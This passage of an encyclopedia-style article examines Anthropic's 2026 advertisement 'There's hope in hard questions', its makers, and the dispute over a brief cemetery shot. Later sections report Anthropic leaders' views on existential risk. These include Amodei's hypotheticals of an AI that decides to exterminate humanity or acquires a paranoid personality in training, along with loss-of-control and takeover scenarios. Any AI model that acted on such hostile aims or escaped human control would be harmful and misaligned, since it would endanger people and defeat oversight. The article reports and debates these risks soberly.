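# Anthropic's "There's hope in hard questions" advertisement and the dispute over its cemetery image

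## Who released the advertisement, when and where it was shown

"There's hope in hard questions" is a 90-second video advertisement that the American artificial intelligence company Anthropic released on July 9, 2026. It opens on a burning house while people off screen ask worried questions about AI. Early on, one speaker asks who will hit the brakes if somebody needs to, and rows of gravestones appear for a moment. About halfway through, the questions turn hopeful. Anthropic presented the film as an invitation to send in hard questions, and promised to report on what it was doing about them. The advertisement aired during a football match, and some viewers thought Anthropic was hinting that AI could kill everyone. Others thought the company was using real dangers to advertise its brand.

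The film is part of the Hard Questions project, in which Anthropic also collects questions from the public on a website and promises to report on the actions it takes in response.

### Anthropic and its public purpose

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that can hold a conversation, summarise documents or write computer code after being trained on very large amounts of text. Claude came out in March 2023, and its best-known competitor is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021 after disagreements over AI safety. They included the siblings Dario Amodei, once OpenAI's vice president of research and now Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now its president. In *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Landymore (2026) called this origin story "a key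 part of the company's mythology" and the advertisement "Anthropic in a nutshell".

"Safety" here includes concerns about ordinary misuse, such as a criminal getting a chatbot to write malicious software. But Anthropic also describes advanced AI as a potential existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or, even if everyone survives, a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In the usual version of this worry, developers build systems that outperform people at almost everything, fail to give them goals that people would endorse, and discover too late that they can no longer correct them or switch them off. People disagree widely about how likely this is. Those who follow the industry have long known that Anthropic both warns of such an outcome and builds some of the most capable AI in the world, but a football audience was probably less aware of this.

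Anthropic's legal form also matters to the dispute, because the company cites it as a reason to believe its intentions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company that Delaware law describes as "intended to produce a public benefit or public benefits". The law requires Anthropic's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, gives that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity in the long term.

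The requirement to "balance" gives the directors wide discretion. They must consider the public purpose, but the rule does not rank it above profit. Under the Delaware Code, a director also owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A member of the public who is frightened of AI therefore has no claim against Anthropic's directors for giving humanity too little weight.

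Anthropic has added a check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of its board. The trust does not give people who send in questions any power over the answers. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the film, Anthropic cited both the trust and its own legal status, and argued that it needed to understand the public's hopes and fears to act in the public interest.

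### The company's position in the summer of 2026

Anthropic released the film a month after announcing its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a restricted set of users. On June 12 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both, using export controls, the rules on what technology American firms may supply to foreigners. Officials let selected users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26, and Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1, eight days before it released the film. A voice in the film asks who would hit the brakes, and the government had just done so for these two products, for less than three weeks.

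Anthropic had another dispute with Washington that year. Jeff Beer, in Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions*, recalled that the company had sued the Trump administration in March for labelling it a supply chain risk, and that OpenAI had moved in to win a government contract of its own. Beer thought the lawsuit had strengthened Anthropic's image as the good guy of the industry. In May, Dario Amodei warned that technology firms, governments and banks had only a narrow window to fix tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. Anthropic had itself raised the film's question about brakes only weeks earlier, when it wrote in a June blog post that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing work on the most advanced AI.

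Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. On June 1 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the regulator, which gave it the option of going public after the review. It published the full filing on October 26, and the shares began trading on November 19. Anthropic therefore had a financial as well as a reputational stake in public opinion that July, though the timing does not prove why it made the film.

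### The makers

Anthropic gave the job to Mother, the advertising agency behind its Super Bowl commercials of February 2026. Those commercials had just won the Film Grand Prix at the Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's awards festival. The fullest credits appear in Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions*, a trade page that otherwise reprints the company's announcement:

- Creative agency: Mother
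- Media agency: Initiative
- Production company: Mother-Made
- Director: Myles McAuliffe

Initiative, as the media agency, would have dealt with the broadcasters, because a media agency plans where an advertisement will run and buys the space or airtime. Creative Moment's *Anthropic asks the hard questions, but has it built your trust?* lists the same credits but omits Initiative. Fast Company Middle East attributed the work to Mother's London office and reported that neither Anthropic nor Mother London had responded to a request for comment by publication.

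The film is largely a montage of still photographs, many of them found by another firm, STALKR, which described the work in *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026). STALKR did several rounds of research with Mother London to help shape the film's look and message, and its European team then negotiated licences for a wide range of photographs. It called some of the imagery outright provocative and said the makers had chosen all of it to raise questions for the viewer. After that process, it is hard to believe that any picture, including the one of the gravestones, was used without being examined.

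The credits in Creative Salon list the brand as Claude, the product, while those in Creative Moment list it as "Anthropic / Claude". STALKR describes the film as the next instalment of an existing campaign, "Keep Thinking", and the film closes with those words as its tagline. Anthropic's announcement focuses instead on the company's mission and the public interest, and doesn't promote a subscription. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can sincerely want to hear from the public and also want the public to think well of its chatbot. But a viewer who saw the film as a Claude commercial was not misreading it, because the people who made it credited it under that name.

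### From the announcement to the backlash

Anthropic published its announcement, with the film embedded, on Thursday, July 9. It also put the film on YouTube with comments open, and the Claude account posted it on X.

Early reaction from the advertising trade was warm. In *Mother's new Anthropic ad*, a July 10 review for the site More About Advertising, Hall (2026) found the film "pretty captivating", approved of its upbeat ending and gave it 8 on the site's creative scale. She did not mention the gravestones. Her only real worry was that the website, by inviting the public to ask anything, would be like a giant newspaper comments section and would draw some obscene questions.

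Landymore reported that the film aired on television that weekend, July 11 and 12, during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. STALKR wrote on July 14 that the film was "airing extensively" during the tournament. The final took place on July 19, ten days after the announcement, so if the World Cup run began with the film's release, it could have covered only the last rounds.

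The 90-second figure also comes from STALKR, a good source for the length because it worked on the film. STALKR called it a "hero film", the trade's term for the main version of a campaign. Agencies often cut shorter versions to fit cheaper slots, so some of the television showings may have been shorter than the 90-second film Anthropic released.

It is harder to establish which countries saw the advertisement, because neither Landymore nor STALKR names a country or a channel. A World Cup quarter-final is broadcast almost everywhere, but national broadcasters usually sell their own advertising breaks, so an advertisement shown in one country may not appear in another.

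The United States is the most likely place for the quarter-final slot. Anthropic had surveyed 52,000 Americans in the first round of its public survey, and the recordings on the project's website, *There's hope in hard questions*, come from people the company met while travelling across the country. However, a London agency made the film, and Anthropic had also surveyed Claude users in 159 countries. There is no good evidence for or against showings elsewhere.

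Criticism grew from about Monday, July 13. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X, "i thought this was satire". Another widely shared post mocked the use of gravestones to illustrate the question of stopping a dangerously powerful AI. On July 14 an engineer on X asked whether anyone could trust Anthropic, a question the film itself raises. Landymore collected these reactions the same day, under a headline telling readers that the advertisement implied AI could kill them all. Also on July 14, STALKR announced that the film had won "widespread acclaim" and had come first in a list of top campaigns in the trade magazine AdAge. STALKR was promoting its own work, but the film did win praise within the trade. Creative Moment, which had no part in the production, called it "a damn good ad" while warning that humility is often a sales technique.

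People who already spent much of the day arguing about AI were at least as important to the backlash as anyone who had tuned in to watch Argentina. The critics Landymore quoted were hardly typical football viewers. One runs Anthropic's main competitor, and another posts under the name "terminally online engineer". It may still be partly true that the film pleased advertising people and then upset everybody else once it reached television, as the order of events suggests.

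The mood outside those circles was also poor. Beer, in Fast Company Middle East, cited a report that AI was the stated reason for 43% of US job cuts in May, and pointed to anger over the data centers AI companies were building. Beer thought the hostile reaction had little to do with the film itself. This is hard to test because nobody showed the same audience a version from a company it liked. It is also hard to reconcile with complaints as specific as the one about the gravestones. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported that the tombstones drew particular scrutiny and that several users asked why they were there at all.

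Reactions to the advertisement were mixed. In TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'*, David Nield quotes YouTube comments calling it "dystopian marketing slop" and "pretty horrifying", but also "profoundly beautiful" and, from one viewer, "the greatest commercial I've ever seen". These few quotations can't show which view was more common. Quite a few commenters gave no opinion of the film and instead asked Anthropic for more access to Claude Fable.

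## What the film shows and says

The film is a series of still photographs, with no presenter or plot. People off screen ask questions over piano music that begins with a single sharp note. *Anthropic prompts hope for the future*, an advertising trade press notice in shots, describes the format as simple and the music as "stripped-back". Creative Moment praised the film's stark pictures against deep black backgrounds.

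The photographs include candid snapshots of everyday life and photojournalism, according to STALKR, which found many of them. *Anthropic’s new Claude film bets on “hard questions” as a brand stance*, on the marketing blog ContentGrip, describes grainy, home-style pictures next to crisper ones. Because the pictures look like personal snapshots and news photographs, the early part of the film does not look much like a commercial. Landymore thought a viewer could easily mistake it for a public service announcement.

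Accounts of the film differ on its length, technique and date. ContentGrip says it runs two minutes, while STALKR says 90 seconds. Visie's *Hope in Hard Questions* (2026), an entry in an online directory of creative work, lists live-action technique and motion graphics, which is hard to reconcile with a montage of stills. Visie also dates the film to August, a month too late. STALKR is the better source on the length and the stills, though some of the stills may include animated graphics.

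### The worried half

Reviewers mostly described the shots that struck them. Only two images can be firmly matched to a spoken line, and the burning house isn't one of them. Free Press Journal and Landymore agree that it opens the film, but neither links it to a question. TechRadar mentions burning buildings, so there may be more than one fire.

The first question that can be firmly matched to an image is "Can AI be trusted?" As a voice asks it, the screen shows what Landymore took for surveillance footage, with software scanning the face of everyone in a crowd. Face recognition software identifies people by comparing their faces on camera with stored photographs. It is a different technology from a chatbot such as Claude. Police forces already use it, so the image illustrates a present use of AI rather than a feared future one. Visie describes a busy road junction under a chaotic digital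 overlay, which could be the same image or a similar one.

The speaker then asks the question about brakes, and the cemetery appears right after it. Most accounts give the line as "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", while Creative Moment and ContentGrip have "if we really need to". The speaker never says what might need braking. It could be one company's product, the whole industry or some future machine that nobody can control.

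A person sleeping in the street also appears around this point. Free Press Journal lists this image between the face recognition and the gravestones. If the list follows the film's order, the sleeper appears shortly before or during the brakes question. But the image would make more sense with the later question about jobs, so the list may follow the film's order only loosely.

In the fullest transcript, published by Fast Company Middle East, the third question is how to ensure that "what we're aiming to achieve" really benefits the majority of people. Creative Moment's reviewer wondered whether benefiting the most people is the most moral aim. This is a standard objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. For example, a future in which AI made most people richer and ruined everyone else would still benefit the majority.

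In the fourth question, the speaker supposes that AI ends up taking almost all of the jobs and asks, "then what does it mean to work?" This leaves aside the more pressing matter of how people would support themselves. The last image on Free Press Journal's list, workers in what looks like a mine, may accompany this question as a picture of hard physical labour. It could equally refer to the minerals used in computer hardware. No reviewer says which line it accompanies.

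The film includes at least one more question, which ContentGrip quotes as "Wait a minute, why do we have to have this stuff?" Hall used a version of it as the headline of her review. Fast Company Middle East's transcript omits it and is therefore incomplete. ContentGrip places it after the line about brakes and before the first hopeful question, so it probably falls in the worried half. It is also the most radical thing anyone in the film is known to say, because the speaker asks why people need AI at all, while the others take AI as given and ask how people will manage it or live with it.

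### The turn

About halfway through, roughly 45 seconds in, a speaker asks, "Could AI help people stop feeling misunderstood?" Another wonders whether AI could help them build more connections in their community, and a third asks, "Can AI help me be a better teacher and a better mom?" The film gathers pace at this point, according to shots, and turns to medicine, care, nature and education.

The pictures in this half attracted much less comment, and nobody has matched them to the lines. The laboratory researchers TechRadar mentions presumably appear near the talk of cures. TechRadar also mentions racks of computer hardware, which could appear in either half because they could represent what AI might discover or the data center that somebody doesn't want next door. Visie describes a child transfixed by a smartphone, which sounds like a worry, though a parent hoping for a better-educated child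 might see it differently.

The speakers' concerns also become more personal. In the first half they mostly ask about "we": whether we can stop, what we are aiming for, why we have to have this stuff. In the second half two of the hopes are about "me", and concern getting to know the neighbours and doing better at work and at home. The film becomes more cheerful by changing the subject, since none of the hopeful lines that reviewers quoted answers a worried one. Nobody says who would hit the brakes, and the hope for a better teacher doesn't address the worry about losing a job.

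The biggest hope is medical, and the speaker hedges it, saying "Maybe it will cure some great things" that people are not yet even close to understanding. This is the only statement among the quoted lines. The last line in the transcript is "What if we started to be more human again?" The speaker assumes that people have become less human and doesn't mention AI. AI could be part of the cause, or it could be the remedy, perhaps by taking over dull work and leaving more time for other people.

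The film puts the worried questions first and the hopeful ones last, so it ends on hope. The same recordings in the opposite order would make a much bleaker film. Anthropic's written announcement opens with four questions that alternate between worry and hope. The first is about who decides the rules for AI, the second about whether AI can give one's children a better future, the third about danger, and the fourth about curing diseases.

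### The closing lines

The film ends with two slogans. "There's hope in hard questions" is new to this campaign, while "Keep thinking" comes from a 2025 film for Claude, also by Mother. AdPulp's *Claude.AI is the AI for problem solvers* quotes that film's narrator, who tells people with problems to keep creating, researching, learning and coding, and finally to "keep thinking". The idea was that Claude helps people to think and doesn't do the thinking for them. Fear's *Claude’s new ad is a refreshing take on AI branding* quotes a description of Claude from the 2025 campaign as "a thinking partner" for people who do not see AI as a shortcut.

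The older slogan, "keep thinking", takes on a slightly different meaning at the end of a film made up of questions. In 2025 it meant that people should keep working on their own problems with Claude's help. In the new film it can also mean that they should keep asking questions about AI, including about Anthropic. TechRadar reported a YouTube comment that called the slogan a strange choice for a technology that generally makes people think less. Anthropic had found the same fear in its surveys, and acknowledged in its announcement that some people worry about losing the ability to think for themselves.

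The slogan "There's hope in hard questions" is more careful than it may seem, because it places the hope in asking, without claiming that AI will turn out well or that anybody has the answers. Anthropic goes further on the project's website, writing that it "exists to answer the hardest questions about AI" and that it builds Claude so that other people can answer their own. This connects the two slogans and comes fairly close to a sales pitch, but television viewers would have to visit the website to read it.

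### What the film leaves out

Although its makers credited the film to Claude, it barely features Claude and does not explain what Claude does. In the accounts of the film, nobody types a question into a chatbot or gets a useful reply, and none of the quoted lines mentions Claude by name. Free Press Journal observed that Anthropic was not promoting its models directly, and ContentGrip noted that the film has questions where an advertisement would normally have product claims.

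The film doesn't contain any answers either. Creative Moment called it "more a collage of questions rather than answers" and thought it stood out from the usual corporate reassurance for that reason. This also has a practical advantage for an advertiser, because a question from a member of the public doesn't commit the company to anything. If Anthropic had said on television that somebody could hit the brakes, critics would have asked who could do it and how.

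Anthropic's announcement also listed concerns about AI falling into the wrong hands and about the devaluing of creative work. Neither comes up in the lines the reviewers quoted, though the face-scanning picture hints at misuse. Those lines don't mention death or human extinction either, and death appears only in the film's pictures.

### Whose voices they are

Anthropic introduced the film by saying that viewers could hear hopes and concerns "from people we've spoken with". TechRadar described the voices as "from real people". Fast Company Middle East more cautiously wrote of "what sounds like recordings". That caution is reasonable, because Anthropic's wording would fit either original recordings of these people or actors reading their words.

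The voices in the film are more likely to be original recordings than actors' performances. Anthropic had recordings of its own and so had little need of actors. The project's website plays the voices of people the company met on its trip around the United States, including Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six years for the diagnosis of a chronic illness and asks whether AI will make diagnosis quicker. The lines in the film also sound unrehearsed. Somebody says "wait a minute", and the speaker who hopes for cures says "things" twice in a row, which a copywriter would probably have corrected. The word "mom" suggests an American speaker, which fits the trip.

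None of this proves that the voices belong to members of the public. Writers can imitate hesitation, and STALKR and shots both call the voices "voiceovers", which can mean actors or members of the public. The credits in Creative Salon name no performers, but they are too short to rule them out. A voice in the film that matched a named speaker on the website would be the best evidence, but no reviewer reported one.

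Even if the voices are real, they would have been heavily selected. Creative Moment wrote that the film followed conversations with more than 120,000 people, and the reviewers between them quoted ten lines. Anthropic and Mother decided which few voices to use and how much of the film to give to hope, so the roughly even split between worry and hope is an editing decision and doesn't measure public opinion.

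### The cemetery shot

The most exact figures for the gravestones come from a viral post, quoted by Landymore, that mocked the film for showing "300 American gravestones for half a second". Landymore's own description was "hundreds of headstones". Half a second is well under one per cent of the 90-second advertisement. That is long enough to recognise a graveyard but far too short to count the stones, so the 300 is either a guess or a rough count from a paused video. The evidence supports little more than that the film shows hundreds of gravestones very briefly.

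The post is less reliable about what is said in the film. Its author wrote that the stones appear when Anthropic asks about stopping a "dangerously powerful superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than any human. No speaker in the published quotations uses that term. The author supplied it, perhaps reasonably, given what Anthropic says elsewhere about the dangers of AI.

The exact moment the cemetery appears is also somewhat uncertain. Landymore writes that a voice finishes the question about brakes and the film "then" cuts to the graves. Free Press Journal describes the voices speaking over the images but doesn't specify which words go with which. If Landymore's more specific version is right, the gravestones appear where a listener would expect an answer. They may also overlap with the beginning of the next question, about benefiting the majority, in which case it is unclear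 which question the image accompanies.

The cemetery's location is uncertain. The alternative text for the still in Landymore's article, a written description for readers who can't see the picture, calls the gravestones American, as the viral post does. Visie calls the place a military cemetery but doesn't name it, and Visie's errors elsewhere make it less reliable. Some coverage identified it as Arlington National Cemetery, the military cemetery in Virginia. That may be correct, but Landymore saw the frame and did not name Arlington, and STALKR describes the imagery without giving locations. Long rows of matching headstones are not enough to identify Arlington, because many of the well over a hundred national cemeteries in the United States look much the same. A military cemetery would bring war to mind more readily than an ordinary graveyard. The photograph's licensing paperwork would probably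 settle the question, since picture agencies normally record the location in the caption.

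## Does the cemetery shot say that AI could kill everyone?

### The reading that made the news

Landymore wrote in Futurism that nobody would need Claude to explain the gravestones, because Anthropic was "clearly acknowledging the fear that AI could kill us all." The headline made a slightly stronger claim, that the advertisement "implies" AI could do so. But a company can acknowledge a fear without sharing it, as airlines do when they run courses for nervous flyers.

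The case for this reading rests mostly on the order of sound and picture. Viewers expect each shot in an edited film to relate to what came just before it, so someone who hears the question of who will hit the brakes, and then sees graves, will probably take the graves as what happens if nobody does. The wording of the question also supports this reading, because brakes are for something that is already moving and might not stop, which is roughly how people who fear losing control of AI describe the problem. The number of stones supports it too, since hundreds of graves suggest a catastrophe rather than a single death.

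But none of this implies that AI could kill everyone. Somebody buried these people and set the stones in rows, and if AI had killed all of humanity, there would be nobody left to do it. Taken literally, the photograph shows that many people died and society carried on. An editor looking for a picture of extinction might have chosen an empty city. This only weakens Landymore's reading a little, because few viewers will reason like this in half a second, and gravestones are a common shorthand for death of any kind.

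The neighbouring pictures further weaken the idea that the cemetery shot means AI could kill everyone. They show face recognition, a person sleeping in the street and workers in a mine, all of which exist today. A viewer who also took the cemetery as a picture of the present would think of people who have already died.

### War and misuse

The cemetery appears to be military, which suggests war, perhaps fought with AI or between countries racing to build it. The face recognition picture fits this reading because it shows what people in power can do with AI, even if the AI has no aims of its own. Anthropic's written announcement also fits, because it mentions the fear of AI in the wrong hands but not extinction.

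Dario Amodei distinguishes these dangers in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing as a new country. One danger is that the country has hostile aims of its own. Another is that it obeys orders, and terrorists use some of its people to cause destruction on a much larger scale than they could manage alone. A dictator or a rogue company might also use it to dominate the world. His other categories are economic disruption and the unpredictable effects of very fast change.

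Military graves fit the terrorists and the dictator better than they fit a machine with its own aims, but the spoken question about who is going to hit the brakes does not. If somebody were misusing AI, it would be more natural to ask who is going to stop them. An arms race is the exception, because both sides might want to slow down without either daring to go first.

In ordinary conversation, people don't separate the misuse of AI from the loss of control over it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "doom" as a catch-all for several routes to catastrophe, including bad actors using AI as a weapon and advanced systems escaping human control. The military look of the stones mainly changes who would be to blame, since a viewer could recognise war graves, think of AI-designed weapons and still conclude that AI might kill everyone.

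### Loss in general

The graves could also stand for a vaguer loss, that of a whole way of living. DesignRush's *Anthropic Opens the Floor for the Public* quotes a line that the other accounts leave out, "We don't want to lose the most beautiful parts of life", and reports that the film ends with a person looking into the sea. The questions about the meaning of work and about being more human also fit this reading, as do the worries about human connection and meaning in life that Anthropic's announcement mentions.

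This is the least convincing explanation. DesignRush doesn't say when the speaker talks about the beautiful parts of life. The explanation would be much stronger if that line played over the gravestones, but the other accounts put the question about brakes there. The makers could also have chosen a photograph of a shuttered shop or an empty playground, which would have suggested a vanishing way of life more clearly than several hundred graves and caused less trouble.

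### What only the makers could settle

Neither Anthropic nor Mother has explained the shot in any of the coverage, and neither replied to Fast Company Middle East before it published. Mother's script or editing notes would show whether somebody chose the cemetery to go with the question about brakes or for rhythm.

A month later, on August 16, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and that a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" was not the way to win that trust back. Amodei thought that most people found talk of AI curing cancer deceptive. This could explain why Anthropic wanted an advertisement with a dark first half, though the film ends with a positive spin and includes a hope for cures. The quoted passage doesn't mention the film or its gravestones.

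Even a full explanation from the makers would show only what they intended. Finding out what the shot communicated would require surveying a representative group of people after they watched the film, and the coverage cites no such survey. The pictures and the published lines support only the narrower claim that many people could die if nobody is able to stop AI. Landymore was right that the shot acknowledges a fear. The idea that everyone could die comes from what viewers already know about Anthropic, whose leaders have been much blunter than the film.

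### What Anthropic's leaders have said outright

People in the AI industry often give their "p(doom)", or probability of doom, which usually means the chance that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Amodei had given a range of 10% to 25%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that when an interviewer asked for his number at a Washington conference on September 17, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

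Amodei's answer was looser than an estimate of the chance of extinction, though his 25% is often treated as one. Axios said the question was about AI destroying humanity. A social media post embedded in a Windows Central report said it was about the chance that AI "ends in disaster", which could include disasters that people would survive. Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" fits either. His two numbers also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a merely disappointing future, so he was probably speaking loosely.

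Amodei was more specific in the January 2026 essay, where he described several ways an AI system might come to exterminate humanity. It might decide that killing people is justified because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players. It might also develop something like a violent or paranoid personality during training. Amodei did not think any of this was inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but he called it a real risk with a measurable probability. He thought humanity's odds were good if people acted carefully.

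In the same essay he asked people to discuss the risks soberly and factually, and complained that some of the least sensible voices in 2023 and 2024 had used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. Showing graves for half a second with no explanation is hard to reconcile with that advice. A single photograph has no room to explain, as an essay does, how likely something is or what would have to go wrong first.

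Anthropic employees made stronger claims about the danger of AI after the film came out. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026, and wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted his next sentence, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

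Coxon spent less time at Anthropic than the headlines suggested. According to TechSpot, he worked at OpenAI from July 2023 and moved to Anthropic only in July 2026, the month of the film. His account of what colleagues believe therefore draws on about three years at OpenAI and two months at Anthropic. He had little to gain from exaggerating on Anthropic's behalf. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his shares in the company had vested, or become his to keep.

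Two people still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about much more capable successors that AI systems would help to build. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Fortune (2026) noted that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity.

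All this is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, whose response Willison quoted, objected that Coxon had mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how either would work. He also objected that Coxon was not an expert in either field. He thought that the public trusts technical people, and that they should be most careful when they raise an alarm. The same objection applies to the cemetery shot, which explains even less than Coxon did.

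Amodei spoke that month mostly about the speed of AI development. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him on September 13 as saying, "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks, and "We need to slow down." In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named loss of control among the dangers. His proposals there suggested an answer to "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", which was largely that no single company could. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments, and those governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to doing so.

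By November, Amodei (2026) was also arguing against a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. This does not quite withdraw the 25% estimate, since a person can estimate where people's choices are likely to lead, but it makes the number less useful as a summary of his view.

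Anthropic also acknowledged the danger in a legal document, its share prospectus of October 26, which warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. These covered both misuse, including the use of AI to build deadly weapons, and loss of control, including systems that take harmful actions without human intervention. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the length of the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

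A long list of risks in the filing is weak evidence of sincerity, because the law requires companies to disclose risks before selling shares and their lawyers have every reason to list too many. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and got the opposite impression from the headlines. He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

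### Whether the film told anyone anything new

People who follow AI learned nothing new about Anthropic's views from the film. Amodei had given his 25% estimate ten months before its release and had written about AI exterminating humanity six months before. The film is mild by comparison and gives no probability or date. If Coxon is right that executives soften their language in public, the film is a fair example, because it conveys the worst fear only through an image. Amodei's January essay doesn't fit Coxon's complaint well, because Amodei used the word "exterminate" in it.

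The audience was new, since a World Cup quarter-final reaches many people who would never read a long essay by the head of an AI company. It is less clear that those viewers took in the message. In September, after Coxon's resignation, Axios described an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely discuss the chance of human extinction. Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views on X. If the film had made that point to the general public in July, people should have been less surprised in September.

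This comparison is imperfect because football viewers and X users are different groups, and nobody knows how many people watched the film attentively. But it suggests that the cemetery shot was a faint hint, which people who already knew about the extinction debate picked up easily and most others missed. Coxon's one plain sentence, without pictures, seems to have conveyed the idea to far more people.

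### Reactions to the image and the tone

Sam Altman's remark is the best known. Most reports quote only the first part, that he thought the film was satire. The technology site TechCrunch quoted more of it in a report that Сизов (2026) published in Ukrainian as *Найновіша реклама Anthropic лякає людей* ("Anthropic's latest advertisement frightens people"). Altman added that he had kept checking whether the account's name was something like "c1audeai", with the number 1 in place of the letter l. He was joking that the film looked like the work of a parody account.

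TechRadar called Altman "not the most neutral of observers", and Anthropic had made fun of his company in its Super Bowl commercials five months earlier. He also probably doesn't find the danger itself ridiculous. According to Axios, he was among the OpenAI leaders who said in early September that AI was speeding into a frightening and uncontrollable phase. He was more likely mocking the film's solemn tone, or just trying to embarrass a rival.

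The other complaints in TechCrunch's report were about the cemetery. One person on X posted the frame and wrote that it was impossible to overstate how awful it was for Anthropic to run an advertisement with that image and the question about brakes. Another shared the same picture and called it the strangest and most sinister part of the film. TechCrunch, which believed the cemetery was Arlington, thought that including the shot had backfired. Neither commenter, as quoted, explained whether they objected to the use of soldiers' graves to advertise a company or to the hint that viewers might end up in graves too. A photograph of an ordinary churchyard would have addressed only the first objection.

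Some critics focused more on what the shot revealed about the company. One called Anthropic an amazing company with the worst corporate communications in history. Another thought the effective altruists there must live in a bubble if they expected people to like the film. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about existential risk. The film reminded TechCrunch's writer of the propaganda sequence in *The Parallax View*, a 1970s thriller about a corporation that brainwashes people into becoming assassins.

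The post that mocked the half-second shot made a different criticism, that it was absurd to show so large a subject so briefly. A longer shot might have been worse, though. Jeff Beer wrote in Fast Company Middle East that AI companies' advertisements trivialise serious issues if they are playful and look disingenuous if they are solemn.

Many of the people arguing about the gravestones saw them in a still that critics posted on X, sometimes with the question about brakes written next to it. They could look at the cemetery for as long as they liked, without the music or the hopeful half of the film. This probably made the shot seem more important and more sinister than it did on television, where it was gone almost at once.

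On YouTube, where people could watch the whole film, the comments were more divided, with praise such as "profoundly beautiful" alongside the insults. TechRadar's headline said the film was "getting widely blasted", but the summary below it called reactions "mixed", which better describes the comments in the article.

These comments are not a representative sample of viewers. People who loved or hated the film had more reason to post than those who saw it during the football and thought nothing of it. Journalists then picked the most quotable remarks they saw. TechCrunch observed that many of the sceptics seemed to work in technology, and some of the YouTube commenters were evidently Claude users already.

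## What Anthropic asked the public, and what it promised in return

### The wording of the promise

In its announcement of the project, Anthropic lists four sample questions about AI and then writes, "It's our job to address them." This is a weaker promise than answering them, since a company can address the worry about jobs by paying economists to study it and still not know how many jobs will disappear. Anthropic is less careful on the project's website, where it writes of "seeking to answer" the questions.

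Anthropic said the project's purposes were to understand people's views on AI and to "transparently chart our progress toward our public benefit goals". It asked readers for "your hardest questions on AI" and suggested subjects: AI's effects on jobs, society and families, how to achieve its potential in science and medicine, and where it could take people next. The suggestions don't include danger, although one of the sample questions at the top is whether AI makes the world more dangerous.

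In return, Anthropic wrote, "we'll publicly track and report the specific actions we're taking to address those questions". It also promised to be open about how it "might fall short of our stated goals". People tend to repeat this second promise more loosely. DesignRush, for example, wrote that Anthropic would report the areas where it falls short, which sounds like a promise to admit failures. The original wording is more hedged, since a report on difficulties that might arise later would satisfy it. It also covers only the goals Anthropic has set for itself, which may not be what the people who wrote in wanted.

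The announcement doesn't say when or where a report will appear. Anthropic did not promise to reply to anyone individually, publish all the questions or say how many people asked each one. Such a promise would be hard to break outright, but it does set a standard. A statement of values would not count as "specific actions", and a report on Anthropic's good works in general would keep only part of the promise, because the actions have to relate to "those questions", which are the ones the public sends in.

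### The website

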